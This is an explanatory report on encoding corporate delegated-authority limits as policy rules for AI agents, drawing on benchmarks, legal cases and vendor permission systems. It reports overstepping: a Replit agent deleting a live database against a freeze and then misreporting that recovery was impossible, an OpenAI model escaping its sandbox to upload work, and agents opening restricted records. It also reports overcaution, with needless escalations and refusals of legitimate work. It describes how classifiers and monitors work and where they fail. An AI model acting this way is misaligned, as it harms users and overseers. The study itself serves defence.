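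*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing rules for agents. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a family member, the software asks the user to inspect the transfer. The paper's rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions. A language model could also write the rules, but the rules it wrote for household robots caught only about 71% of the hazards. AgentSpec works as a blocklist, whereas Progent is an allowlist and blocks any call that no rule permits.

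The table gives the main results for Progent and for the system that Sankar and colleagues built. The benchmarks differ, so the results don't show which system is better.

| Source | What the test measured | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Successful attacks, AgentDojo benchmark | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Shi and colleagues | Successful attacks, ASB benchmark | 70.3% | 3.9% |
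| Sankar and colleagues | Successful direct attacks, DTap benchmark | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Sankar and colleagues | Ordinary tasks completed, DTap benchmark | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| Sankar and colleagues | Customer-service tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |

Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who accepted every request to widen the policy, so the improvement came from the rules a language model wrote for each task, not from the user refusing requests. On AgentDojo, only 6% of policy updates needed approval, so a more careful user would have had little extra work.

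Completion of ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5% because the policy fitted the tasks badly. Sankar and colleagues had let the agents read records but not change them, so most tasks that required a change failed. In telecoms, where ordinary tasks rarely required a change, completion hardly moved and successful direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The engine also checks only calls, so it cannot stop an agent from giving a customer harmful advice in its reply.

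In newer systems, the rules depend more on what the agent has already done. Suppose a user asks an agent to refund whoever sent them money last week. A policy in the language that Tiffany and colleagues designed can require the agent to read the transaction history first, then send money only to a sender and in an amount listed there. They calculated that, even if an attacker controlled the agent completely, their policies would rule out 93–95% of attacks in AgentDojo but only 62–85% in Toolathlon, which has longer tasks.

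The form of the check also affects how long it takes. *NOMOS* reports that having a language model verify each change added 74% to the average running time of simulated airline conversations, while a fixed rule took microseconds.

Research on the "ask" outcome is less developed than research on refusals. *VEPA* leaves escalation to future work, and Tiffany and colleagues send refusals back to the agent to avoid burdening people. AgentSpec, Progent and Trident can refer a decision to the user, but applying a schedule of delegated authority also requires choosing between a manager, a finance director and a board.

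A June 2026 framework concentrates on who gave an agent its authority. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, treat people, agents and resources as points in a network and each delegation as a link. A delegation can be limited to certain resources, expire at a set time, restrict further delegation or require approval from several people. They prove that an agent can have access to a resource only if:

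- some human has access to that resource
- an unbroken chain of valid delegations runs from that human to the agent
- the agent has an active session in an area that covers the resource.

Removing a link therefore cuts off every agent that depends on it. The proof assumes, among other things, that the original permissions are sound, and enforcement works only if every access goes through the check. Even then, tracing an agent's access to an employee does not establish that the employee approved a particular act.

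Ibrahim and Li tested the framework's speed on synthetic versions of a shared drive and a workplace chat system. With 1,000 users and about 786,000 recorded relationships, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds, but the average check took a little over twice as long as it did without the agent rules. They did not measure how many harmful acts the framework would prevent.

### Authority that another company can check

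A supplier cannot see the purchasing company's policy engine. The Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which Blycha and colleagues proposed in November 2026, would let the supplier's software check an agent's authority before accepting an order.

A company would register its agent, link it to an identified legal person, and then write the agent's mandate in both ordinary legal language and code. A component called the legal interlock would compare each act with the mandate and return one of four verdicts: allow, deny, escalate to a person, or forward. It would forward an act when the answer depends on information held elsewhere, such as a 30-day total shared by several agents.

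When dealing with a supplier, the agent would present a signed credential. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has authority to buy data licences for up to A$50,000 until the end of 2026. It proposes a purchase of A$12,000, and the seller's software confirms that the agent is registered and the purchase is within its limit, and finds no record that its authority has been revoked. A sub-agent's credential can never give it more authority than the agent that created it has. For some acts, such as very large payments, separately run systems would each have to approve.

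Expiry dates matter more in this arrangement than inside one company. Blycha and colleagues note that cancelling an agent's authority does not by itself end the apparent authority on which an outsider may rely. Their system would send the cancellation to the other companies' software, but some might not receive it immediately. If credentials last 24 hours, a supplier's software that missed the message can keep accepting a cancelled one for at most a day.

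The proposal is much less tested than the research systems. Blycha and colleagues are running simulations on a supercomputer but have not yet published the results. They say the architecture prevents certain failures, but they describe these statements as design claims, which still need a formal specification and an explicit account of the attacks the architecture must withstand. The protocol for presenting credentials also lacks a detailed technical specification. The companies behind the architecture have filed provisional patent applications, so they have a commercial interest in its adoption.

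Some of the limits would remain even if the simulations went well. An agent could mislead customers about prices while obeying its spending limit and dealing only with approved companies, if nobody had written a rule against that. For most acts, the system would discover only afterwards that two companies had applied different versions of a contract. A sub-agent created outside the approved route would have no credential, so participating suppliers would refuse to deal with it, but other suppliers could still take its orders.

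## Where does the translation from law to software fail?

A policy engine can apply the purchasing company's limits without a single mistake and still permit an order that the board would have refused. The case for relying on such an engine rests on five premises:

1. The legal lists pick out the acts that matter.
2. They describe those acts in terms that software can observe.
3. Software can match what an agent does to the acts on the list.
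4. A limit has the same effect outside the organisation as inside it.
5. The written rule contains whatever made it safe to delegate to people.

All five are mostly true of toner orders, but each fails for other acts. If all five were true of every act, a company could copy its schedule of delegated authority into code and treat an AI agent much like a new employee.

### Lists written for people

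Whoever gives a human buyer a £5,000 limit has some idea of how many orders a buyer places and how many go wrong. Suppose a buyer places 1,000 orders a year and gets one in 100 wrong, or ten in total. An agent that places 20,000 orders a year and gets one in 500 wrong has a fifth of the buyer's error rate, but it places 40 bad orders under the same limit.

Running totals for each supplier limit spending less than they seem to. The purchasing agent can spend £20,000 a month with each supplier, so with 60 suppliers it can spend £1.2 million without asking anyone, although even the finance director can't approve a single order of that size. A human buyer would take weeks to place the 240 orders, and in that time somebody in the warehouse would ask about the deliveries, but an agent could place them all in a morning. A limit on total daily spending would fix this, but the company's old schedule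 probably has none because no buyer worked fast enough to need one.

Many entries in a schedule also guard against temptations that software doesn't have, such as abusing expense claims or hiring relatives. But an AI agent may overspend for reasons that would not occur to a human buyer. For example, it might order the same part from three suppliers to make sure that one arrives and the task counts as finished.

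Schedules mostly list acts that commit the organisation, such as paying and signing, and seldom restrict reading. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested 11 model configurations on 100 office tasks. Each task had an authorised and an unauthorised version, distinguished by a fact in the company's records. In one example, an agent that has to pay an invoice to a new recipient should check that the recipient has passed verification before opening their confidential bank record.

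Google's two Gemini 4 configurations never carried out a prohibited payment or similar act. But in about a third of the unauthorised versions, they opened a protected record before checking whether they were allowed to, and then refused the request. That would be a success under a schedule of payment limits. Across all the models, 78.3% of the 1,115 violations were early reads of this kind, though the share would have been lower if fewer tasks had restricted reading.

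### An order that passes every limit

Suppose the purchasing agent hires a lifting platform for £3,000 so that contractors can repair the warehouse roof. The order is within the £5,000 limit, and the company has bought little from this hire firm in the past month. But the terms include an uncapped indemnity, under which the company must reimburse the hire firm for any claim arising from the platform's use. If the platform falls on a passer-by, the company could owe millions.

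Most directors would probably call that contract "material", but its price doesn't show that. The engine's check for "standard" terms helps only if somebody has recorded these terms as non-standard, and the hire firm may use them with every customer.

The company could instead count the most it might ever have to pay under a contract. A contract with an unlimited indemnity would then exceed every limit and go to the board. Many ordinary contracts would also go to the board and take up its meetings, because software licences and equipment hire agreements often include some uncapped liability. The company could exempt routine contracts such as photocopier hire, but it would then need to define which contracts are exempt.

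The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature of general language open texture. As *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains, Hart thought a rule has a "core of settled meaning" and a "penumbra of doubt". A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but it may or may not cover bicycles or toy cars. Better drafting can shrink the penumbra but can't remove it, because nobody can foresee every case.

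Lon Fuller, replying to Hart in 1958 about a rule banning vehicles from a park, imagined local people who want to mount a working military truck there as a war memorial. A truck is certainly a vehicle, so any doubt about whether the ban applies must come from its purpose. The same difficulty arises in contracts, where a promise to replace any lost keys, however many, is literally an unlimited indemnity, but no board wants to be asked to approve it.

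Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a 30 mph speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive carefully. Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules take more effort to write and less to apply, so they are worth writing for situations that come up often. This favours numerical limits for toner orders and standards such as "material" for unusual contracts. Mitie's board roughly follows this pattern, since it defines its reserved decisions mostly in words and keeps its financial limits in a separate register.

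However, a standard needs someone to apply it consistently. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that courts have appeals and precedents to keep their readings of vague laws consistent, while methods of training AI on written principles have nothing comparable. In their example, GPT-4 operates a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. When a couple wants to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus, GPT-4 locks them in the lift for their own safety, then later releases them because keeping them there has begun to look more harmful.

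A company can find out how vague its own rule is before relying on it. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose asking a group of people how a policy applies to a set of test cases. In simplified form, if a share *x* of the group answers "yes" on a case, their disagreement is:

4*x*(1 − *x*)

The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the group splits evenly. If nine of ten managers think the platform contract is material, the score is 0.36. If they split five to five on an 18-month cleaning contract, the score is 1, and the company should add a number or a worked example to the rule. The average score over all cases measures the policy's ambiguity.

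### What a tool call leaves out

Even a precise rule fails if the software can't identify the act it applies to. An email that reads "Tuesday is fine" may confirm a meeting or accept an £80,000 offer. The tool call is the same in both cases, but the two may need different answers. Armesto and Kolb note that an instruction to "notify the customer" could mean drafting a message, sending it, logging it or asking for approval. They add that a supervisor's approval of a whole workflow can authorise steps that would otherwise be forbidden.

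Giving the checker more context helps. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a checking model that reads the conversation as well as the proposed call. On simulated airline tasks, this model raised the share of tasks that agents got right in all four attempts by 6 to 12 percentage points.

Sometimes the conversation doesn't include the fact that decides whether an action is allowed. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), the models lacked the organisational facts on which the policy depended, so each one broke it in 54 to 59 of 60 risky cases. A separate checker with access to those facts judged about 93% of cases correctly.

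The deciding fact, such as why an agent wants 40 laptops, is often not recorded. If the schedule treats a new project differently from routine replacements, somebody has to label the order, and in practice that will often be the agent. The engine then relies on the agent's own description of what it is doing.

Such descriptions can also introduce rules that nobody made. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) finds that when one agent hands a long task to another with a written summary, the summary sometimes adds approval requirements. A likely source was a vague line in the agents' instructions, "Some actions need approval." When the researchers replaced it with a sentence limiting approval to actions for which the rules or the user's request require it, requests for unnecessary approval fell from 278 to 112 in 1,920 episodes. Requests for necessary approval hardly changed.

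Matching an action to an approval can be difficult even when the intended action is known. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compared agents' tool calls with the calls proposed in its test scenarios. A strict automatic comparison accepted only 600 of 1,011 calls. Two people who checked a sample estimated that about 95% did what was intended, and most of the mismatches were differences in formatting. An engine that used the strict comparison to check orders against approvals would send many harmless calls back to the manager.

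### When the company is bound anyway

Suppose the purchasing agent accepts the hire firm's terms by email, which the engine doesn't check. The company never authorised the agent to accept an unlimited indemnity, but the hire firm doesn't know that.

If the buyer were human, the hire firm might rely on apparent authority. Apparent authority has to come from the company's own words or conduct, so it adds little for an AI agent to write "I am authorised to accept these terms". But the company gave the agent a company email address and honoured its last dozen orders. Those facts would help the hire firm argue that the company had agreed, whether or not a court applies the doctrine to software.

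The company may also bind itself later by ratifying an unauthorised act. A principal who approves an act afterwards normally gives it the same effect as if it had been authorised from the start. The principal must generally know the important facts, but approval can be implied, for example if the principal knowingly keeps the benefit.

Suppose the platform is in use on the roof, a second AI agent has paid the invoice, and no employee has read the terms. It is unclear whether the company "knows" about an indemnity that exists only in its email archive. A court might also treat the question as one of acceptance by conduct, because the AI agent is not an agent in law. Either way, payment weakens the company's position. An engine that finds an unauthorised contract should therefore hold the payment and alert a person the same day. It shouldn't withhold the money indefinitely, because the contract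 may already be binding.

A company can be liable without either doctrine. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which someone reasonably relies and loses money. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it also linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel.

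Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on that page. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the website more than another, or check one against the other. It awarded interest, fees and C$650.88, which was the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. The airline therefore had to give the discount that its own policy refused.

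*Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, treats the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and concerned false information, so it doesn't settle whether a contract that an AI agent makes without authority is binding. *Mobley v Workday*, decided in July 2024, doesn't settle this either. According to Blycha and colleagues, the federal court in California let a claim proceed on the basis that a supplier of AI screening software had acted as the employer's agent, so the alleged agent was the supplier, a legal person, rather than the software.

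An older case, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), is closer to a purchasing agent. Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld cryptocurrency trades that software had made at about 250 times the market price. The court decided whether the party that profited had known of a mistake by looking at what its programmer knew when writing the program. This test works for a program that follows fixed instructions, but it would be harder to apply to a language model, because nobody wrote the particular decision into it.

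A signed credential like the one that Blycha and colleagues propose would show the hire firm the limit. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) give a hypothetical example of what could go wrong without one. A doctor's AI agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats it as a doctor who can watch the patient's video assessment, but the agent can process only text. It makes a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks its brief warning that some information went unused. If the agent's credentials had stated its limits, the portal could have asked for a human review.

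### What the schedule leaves unwritten

A spending limit is never the only restraint on a buyer. Buyers can lose their jobs, and members of a profession can lose their licences. Many buyers are loyal to their employer or would be embarrassed to explain a bad contract. A buyer who sees safety harnesses at a third of the usual price may suspect a problem and ask a colleague, even though the order is only £900 and no rule requires them to ask.

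An AI agent lacks most of these restraints, and how readily it asks for help depends on the model in ways that are hard to predict. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) reports that GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differ by 38 percentage points in their implicit thresholds for escalating, and that two models in the Qwen3.5 family differ by 25. Changing models may therefore change how often a company's agent asks for help, even if the company's policy stays the same. But the paper also reports that models made close to the best possible decisions when they reasoned for longer and were told how serious errors would be, which is a more direct way to adjust caution than any employer has with a human buyer.

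People also depart from a rule when following it seems wrong. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that other researchers had given to 61 American federal judges. A passenger was seriously injured in a car accident, and her losses for pain and suffering and similar harms come to $750,000. In the experiment, Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The judge must decide which state's law applies.

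Half the versions use a rule under which the law of the place where the accident happened applies. The other half use a standard under which the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case applies. The experiment's designers took this to mean the state where both people lived. GPT-5 gave the designers' answer in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it 52% of the time. The judges applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%, so some of them may have been avoiding a result they thought unjust.

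GPT-5's strict obedience is mostly what a company wants when an agent applies an escalation rule, because a limit is useless if the agent ignores it whenever it seems unfair. But a strictly obedient agent also buys the suspiciously cheap harnesses, so the company still needs somebody who will question an order that breaks no rule. People don't reliably do this either, as Barings found when Nick Leeson's superiors kept sending him money.

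### Bright lines and asking by default

The company could address these problems by replacing each vague term with a bright line, a test that needs no judgement. Instead of "material", it could list any indemnity, any exclusive deal, any term over 12 months and any safety equipment from a new supplier. That list would catch the platform, the cleaning contract and the harnesses, but also the promise to replace lost keys.

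Vague words are hard to keep out of such lists. Under the test prompt in *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a model should involve a person only when an act is "materially risky", as indicated by signs such as "external", "destructive", "sensitive" and "costly". The list is better than the phrase alone, but the model must still judge what counts as "sensitive" or "costly".

A second reply is to escalate by default, so that the engine asks a person about anything not on an allowlist. This can produce many unnecessary questions. According to Pochampally's summary of SteerBench-Work, when models misjudged a proposed act, they held up authorised work far more often than they allowed unsafe work.

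Adding more checkers can make escalation decisions worse. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) turned 600 situations from accident and emergency reports into 2,400 requests that put different kinds of pressure on the model, and tested whether eight models would correctly comply, refuse or escalate. On average, a single agent chose correctly 59% of the time and escalated 3.8% of the requests that it should have settled itself. When three specialist agents split the work of checking for policy violations, hidden harm and a need for oversight, and a final agent combined their views, accuracy fell to 55% and needless escalation rose to 28.3%.

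All three specialists were looking for reasons not to comply, so dividing the work differently might give better results. Stronger models are also now available. But a company that has legal, security and finance agents review every purchase would have a similar setup. Whether people answer the extra questions well is a separate problem.

### Can a model decide what is "material"?

The company could also ask a language model to read each contract and apply the vague term. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) combines a model's judgment with fixed rules. In its examples, a payment above a threshold always goes to a person, while a model helps assess whether an agent should write a file outside its approved folders.

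*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) suggests that models understand more than the letter of a rule. Their judgements about violations depended on both the rule's text and its purpose, as people's do. Prompt wording affected the answers but did not remove this pattern. A good model would therefore probably notice that an unlimited indemnity on a lifting platform matters more than one on lost keys.

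Setting an escalation threshold is harder than identifying the relevant facts, because it also requires deciding how to weigh them. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) tested eight models on questions of reasonableness and found that they identified which facts matter to ordinary people, but were less reliable about how much each fact matters.

Older models gave inconsistent answers. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 insurance scenarios, each with nine versions of the question, and compared the answers with those of 1,338 people. Their illustrative example, based on a real dispute, is whether a contractor's cover for "landscaping" included putting in a trampoline. Small changes to the question, such as asking "no or yes?" instead of "yes or no?", could reverse a model's answer, and the models' judgements were at best moderately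 correlated with people's.

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) asked three models the same 500 questions repeatedly, without changing the wording. The models gave conflicting answers to about 11%, 43% and 50% of the questions. A legal expert reviewed pairs of opposite answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The models may have been unstable partly because the questions had more than one defensible answer.

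GPT-5's 200 identical results suggest that newer models are much more consistent. But Posner and Saran doubt that the "most significant relationship" standard has only one right answer, and some of the judges who disagreed with GPT-5 may simply have weighed the facts differently. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that when an American judge consulted a language model about the meaning of "landscaping" in the trampoline case, the question assumed that the word had one correct meaning. A model that always gives the same answer in effect fixes one meaning for the company, and the board may never learn that there was a choice.

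He et al. suggest two ways to reduce this freedom. One rewrites a rule until different interpreters agree on what it means, and the other instructs the model how to interpret rules, much as courts follow set principles for reading statutes. Both made a panel of model judges significantly more consistent on 5,000 real conversations. A company could add something like precedent by recording each board ruling on what counts as "material" and giving the relevant ones to the model. Models can agree with each other and still misinterpret what the board meant, so people should check a sample of their decisions.

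The safest arrangement is to let the model add questions but never remove them. In an invented example, the agent places 1,000 orders a month, five of them material, and the model flags 90% of the material orders and 3% of the others. The model then sends about 34 orders a month to a person, four or five of them material, and misses about one material order every two months. The numerical limits still apply to the missed order, so the company is no worse protected than it was without the model.

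### Do agents stop when a written policy requires it?

Models follow clear rules well. Pochampally gave three models written policies that settled whether they should act or ask. Their accuracy, averaged over the cases that called for acting and those that called for asking, was between 97.3% and 100%. In all six errors, a model asked when it should have acted. The same models also decided correctly at all 17 decision points adapted from a retail customer service benchmark.

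AI models did worse when the user's instruction left the limits of their authority unclear. DelegationBench has 156 short scenarios, such as an instruction to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a file to the bin is reasonable, while deleting it permanently may need permission. Pochampally tested ten models on 48 of the scenarios, first showing them a proposed act to judge and then giving them tools to do the task themselves. Every model asked the user less often when it had to do the task itself. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

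The two settings differed in several respects, so the experiment doesn't show why the rate fell. But a company that tests an agent by asking what it would do may badly overestimate how often it will stop. AuthorizationBench, which Pochampally also summarises, measured what agents did in 286 tasks based on 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority. The tested agents overstepped in between 10.5% and 26.6% of runs, and prompt injection led them to do so less often than ordinary pressure did.

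Office agents also have to find the relevant policy and the facts it depends on. Each task in Zhao and Lin's test had an authorised and an unauthorised version, and an agent passed only if it completed the work in the first and avoided harm in the second. The best configuration, GPT 6.2 Astra, passed 59.8% of tasks, and Gemini 4 Neon passed 59.3%. Neon passed 94.8% of tasks that did not restrict reading but only 10.3% of those that did. Astra was more careful with records but explicitly refused or deferred 31.8% of legitimate requests. The researchers kept some tasks because models had found them hard, so agents should do better on ordinary office work.

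Only 9.3% of the violations were wrong decisions by an agent that already had enough evidence. In a separate set of 12 tasks with restricted records, Zhao and Lin gave four models a short checklist that named the policy and the conditions to confirm, without revealing whether those conditions were met. The models' success rates rose from between 30.6% and 86.1% to at least 97.2%. A company should therefore write out the checks for each type of act and give them to the agent with the task. The policy engine can also keep a restricted record closed until the check has succeeded.

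## What must AI agents ask permission for today?

A policy engine can refer an action to a person only if somebody has decided that the action needs approval. Companies that sell AI agents have to decide this for customers whose businesses they don't know. Most start with a list of actions that are hard to undo and let customers add to it. Coding agents have some of the most detailed lists, because they can run almost any command on a programmer's computer.

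### Rules for a coding agent

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can write three kinds of rule. An allow rule lets the agent use a tool without approval, an ask rule makes the program prompt the user each time, and a deny rule blocks the tool. The program, rather than the model, enforces these rules. It checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so an allow rule can't override a deny rule.

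A team might allow the command that runs its tests, require the agent to ask before running "git push", which sends code to a shared repository, and deny "terraform destroy", which can delete a company's servers. Each is a named act, like declaring a dividend in Mitie's schedule. But the rules match a command as written, and the same command can often be written in more than one way.

If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the session's permission mode. Anthropic offers six:

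| Mode | What happens to an act that no rule covers |
|---|---|
| Manual | The program asks the user before most file edits, commands and network access |
| Accept edits | File changes in the working folder go ahead, and most other commands still need approval |
| Plan | The agent investigates and writes a plan, and edits normally wait until the user approves it |
| Auto | A second model reviews the act instead of the user |
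| Don't ask | The program refuses anything that would need a prompt |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything goes ahead |

Claude Code used to start in Manual mode by default. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code have started in auto mode unless the user or organisation chooses otherwise. In auto mode, a model decides most of the permission questions that a person used to answer. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for American health data still start in Manual mode.

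A setting in a project's folder cannot turn auto mode on, presumably because anyone who supplied the project's files, including the agent, could otherwise loosen the controls.

### When the reviewer is a model

In auto mode, the program applies the user's rules first. It then allows read-only actions and most edits in the working folder, and sends nearly everything else to the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. By default, the classifier blocks dozens of kinds of actions, including production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage and changes to access permissions.

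Some entries depend on what happened earlier in the session. The agent may delete a job it created, but not a database that existed before the session began, unless the user named that database. A list of forbidden commands could not make this distinction, because the command may be the same in both cases.

Other entries protect the controls on the agent. The agent may not approve its own changes to shared code, start another agent that runs without human approval or a sandbox (an isolated environment), or send keystrokes to its own control window.

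The user can lift many of these blocks by approving the action in the conversation, but the approval has to be specific. "You can force-push" has no effect unless the user also names the branch that the push would overwrite. Each approval covers one act unless the user makes it a standing approval. The user can also add a restriction, such as "wait until I review before deploying", and the agent's own view that the user has finished reviewing doesn't lift it.

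But the classifier rereads such a restriction from the conversation at every check, rather than from a stored rule. In a long session, the program may shorten the conversation and lose the message containing it, so Anthropic advises users who want a guarantee to write a deny rule.

The program goes back to asking the user for permission after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in total. If the classifier blocks one action in 50, the agent will reach the limit of 20 after about 1,000 reviewed actions. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. In an automated run with nobody to ask, the agent skips the action and continues with the rest of its work.

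The classifier also handles sub-delegation. It reviews the task before a sub-agent starts, the sub-agent's acts under the same rules as its parent's, and the finished work before the parent reads the report. A sub-agent's own configuration cannot give it a more permissive mode. If the final review finds a problem, the parent still receives the report, with a warning attached.

The program removes the results of the agent's tool calls from the requests it sends to the classifier, so that hostile text on a web page can't influence the classifier directly. But the classifier may also miss a legitimate reason to stop. If the agent opens a file stating that a customer has withdrawn consent, the classifier doesn't see that text.

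The program restricts reading less than writing. It asks the user for permission the first time the agent's file tools open something outside the working folders. If the user allows all such reads, it doesn't ask again. A company with confidential records would need stricter rules, because agents in Zhao and Lin's tests often opened protected records before checking whether they were allowed to.

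The default list has no spending limit either, so an agent that starts an expensive computing job in an approved account might not break any of its rules. When the program asks for approval, it asks whoever is running the session, so a trainee can approve a production deployment as easily as the head of engineering, unless another company system prevents it.

### A deleted database and an unauthorised upload

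In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to freeze the code and change nothing without his permission. The agent then ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives. It also told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

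Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating the development database from the live one, and started work on a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing anything. Separating the databases is the stronger measure because, unlike Lemkin's freeze, it doesn't depend on the agent obeying an instruction.

The agent's mistake about restoring the data also matters for escalation rules. If a rule is stricter for irreversible acts, whether data can be restored should be checked against the backup system, because an agent that wrongly believes an act is reversible would otherwise go ahead without asking.

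The second incident involved a long-running model that was not supposed to have outside access. According to OpenAI, the model took about an hour to find a weakness in its sandbox, then got round the restrictions and uploaded work to a public code repository on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on the upload. Deleting a public upload may not undo it, since anyone could already have copied the material.

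OpenAI concluded that approving or blocking single actions is no longer enough for agents that work for hours, days or weeks, and that monitoring must cover the whole sequence of actions. Knight Capital's router is an older example of the same problem, because each of its orders looked ordinary. OpenAI also says it runs its own persistent agents with sandboxes, automatic review and a separate identity for each agent.

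A court may soon examine such safeguards. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models. The state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

### Browsing, buying and the scope of a task

An agent that uses a web browser can buy things, send messages and accept terms, so developers have mostly required confirmation for acts that affect other people or cost money. At its launch in July 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent had to ask before making a purchase, needed the user to watch while it sent an email, and was trained to refuse bank transfers. In December 2025 Google described similar rules for its agent in Chrome, which asks before it completes a purchase, sends a message or signs in with a saved password.

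Google also sells a model that other developers can use to build computer-use agents. The model can label a proposed click as needing the user's confirmation, and the developer's program must then prompt the user. Confirmation therefore depends on the model's label, and if the model doesn't identify a button as completing a purchase, the user may never see a prompt.

These lists contain named acts, but a browser agent will meet many situations that no list covers. For those, OpenAI relies partly on its Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) told models to stay within a scope agreed with the user, which covers which sub-goals they may pursue, which side effects they may cause and when they should stop. In March 2026, OpenAI said that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects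 in the real world.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announced a revision organised around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI says it made the change because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Agency law takes a similar approach to actual authority.

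The Spec ranks its principles by who can change them. Users can't override a root-level principle, but they can explicitly override a user-level one. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new editions and finds that OpenAI moved the principle about controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level. A user could therefore tell a shopping agent not to report small delivery charges. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an AI model's view that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already authorise.

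Several other changes affect when an agent should ask:

- If the user might not endorse a request after thinking about it, the model should check.
- The model should not get round a restriction through delegation or indirect action, a rule close to the old maxim against sub-delegation.
- It should treat its side effects as real unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise, even if the task looks like a test.
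- It should support human oversight and correction, and should not resist being shut down.

Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, describes one of the new examples, in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks first when a supplier's bank details have changed. This is a good escalation rule for bills of any amount, because a change of bank details is a common sign of fraud and software can detect it by comparing two account numbers.

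The Spec also warns models against treating a request made in one situation as a lasting preference. If a manager once asked for next-day delivery, the agent shouldn't pay extra for it every time. Preferences inferred from earlier conversations can never override an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank.

However, the Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and Cornelißen quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A company could therefore use the bank-details example as a rule in its policy engine, but it shouldn't assume that the model will apply the rule on its own.

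### Controls inside a company

Amazon's AgentCore, a service for running agents, includes a policy engine called Policy, with rules written in the Cedar language. A rule can let a customer service agent pay refunds below a set amount. Cedar can't refer a request to a person, so a company that wants a manager to decide on larger refunds has to add the approval step itself.

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives each agent its own identity in the company's directory, so the company can tell the agent's acts in its logs from those of the employee it works for. The directory entry also names a human sponsor, who is responsible within the company for the agent's purpose and for deciding whether to keep it. Most products record less than this, but the company, not the sponsor, remains the accountable person.

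The Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different companies pause a shared task by marking it "input-required", or "auth-required" if the task needs further credentials. The protocol doesn't require a human to provide the input, so if another agent assigned the task, it could answer without telling anybody. Zhu and Cai conclude that such protocols help systems work together but do not establish trustworthy delegation. A company that needs a manager's decision has to write that requirement into its own agent's rules.

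None of these tools creates the company's schedule, and many companies don't have one for agents. Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, cites a survey by the training organisation SANS in which 41% of organisations said they used generative AI for security work under a strict policy, and another 39% said they used it informally with no policy.

Zeltser's matrix is a table for recording what a company has authorised. It has one row for each workflow in which an agent's mistakes would be costly or hard to reverse, and each row records five decisions:

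| Column | For an agent that removes phishing emails (invented entries) |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | May read mailboxes and quarantine messages alone, but may only recommend permanent deletion |
| Accountable person | Head of security operations |
| Gate | An analyst approves each permanent deletion |
| Residual risk | A real message may sit in quarantine, from which staff can restore it |
| Reevaluation trigger | Any wrongly deleted message, or 30 June 2027 |

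The agent has different levels of autonomy for different acts within the same job, so the company doesn't have to either trust it with everything or approve everything it does. Each row also expires, unlike the purchasing agent's original limits. But the matrix is a policy document, and Zeltser notes that the company needs to enforce each row through its tools' permission settings, or through a manual check where those settings fall short.

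### What the user signs when an agent pays

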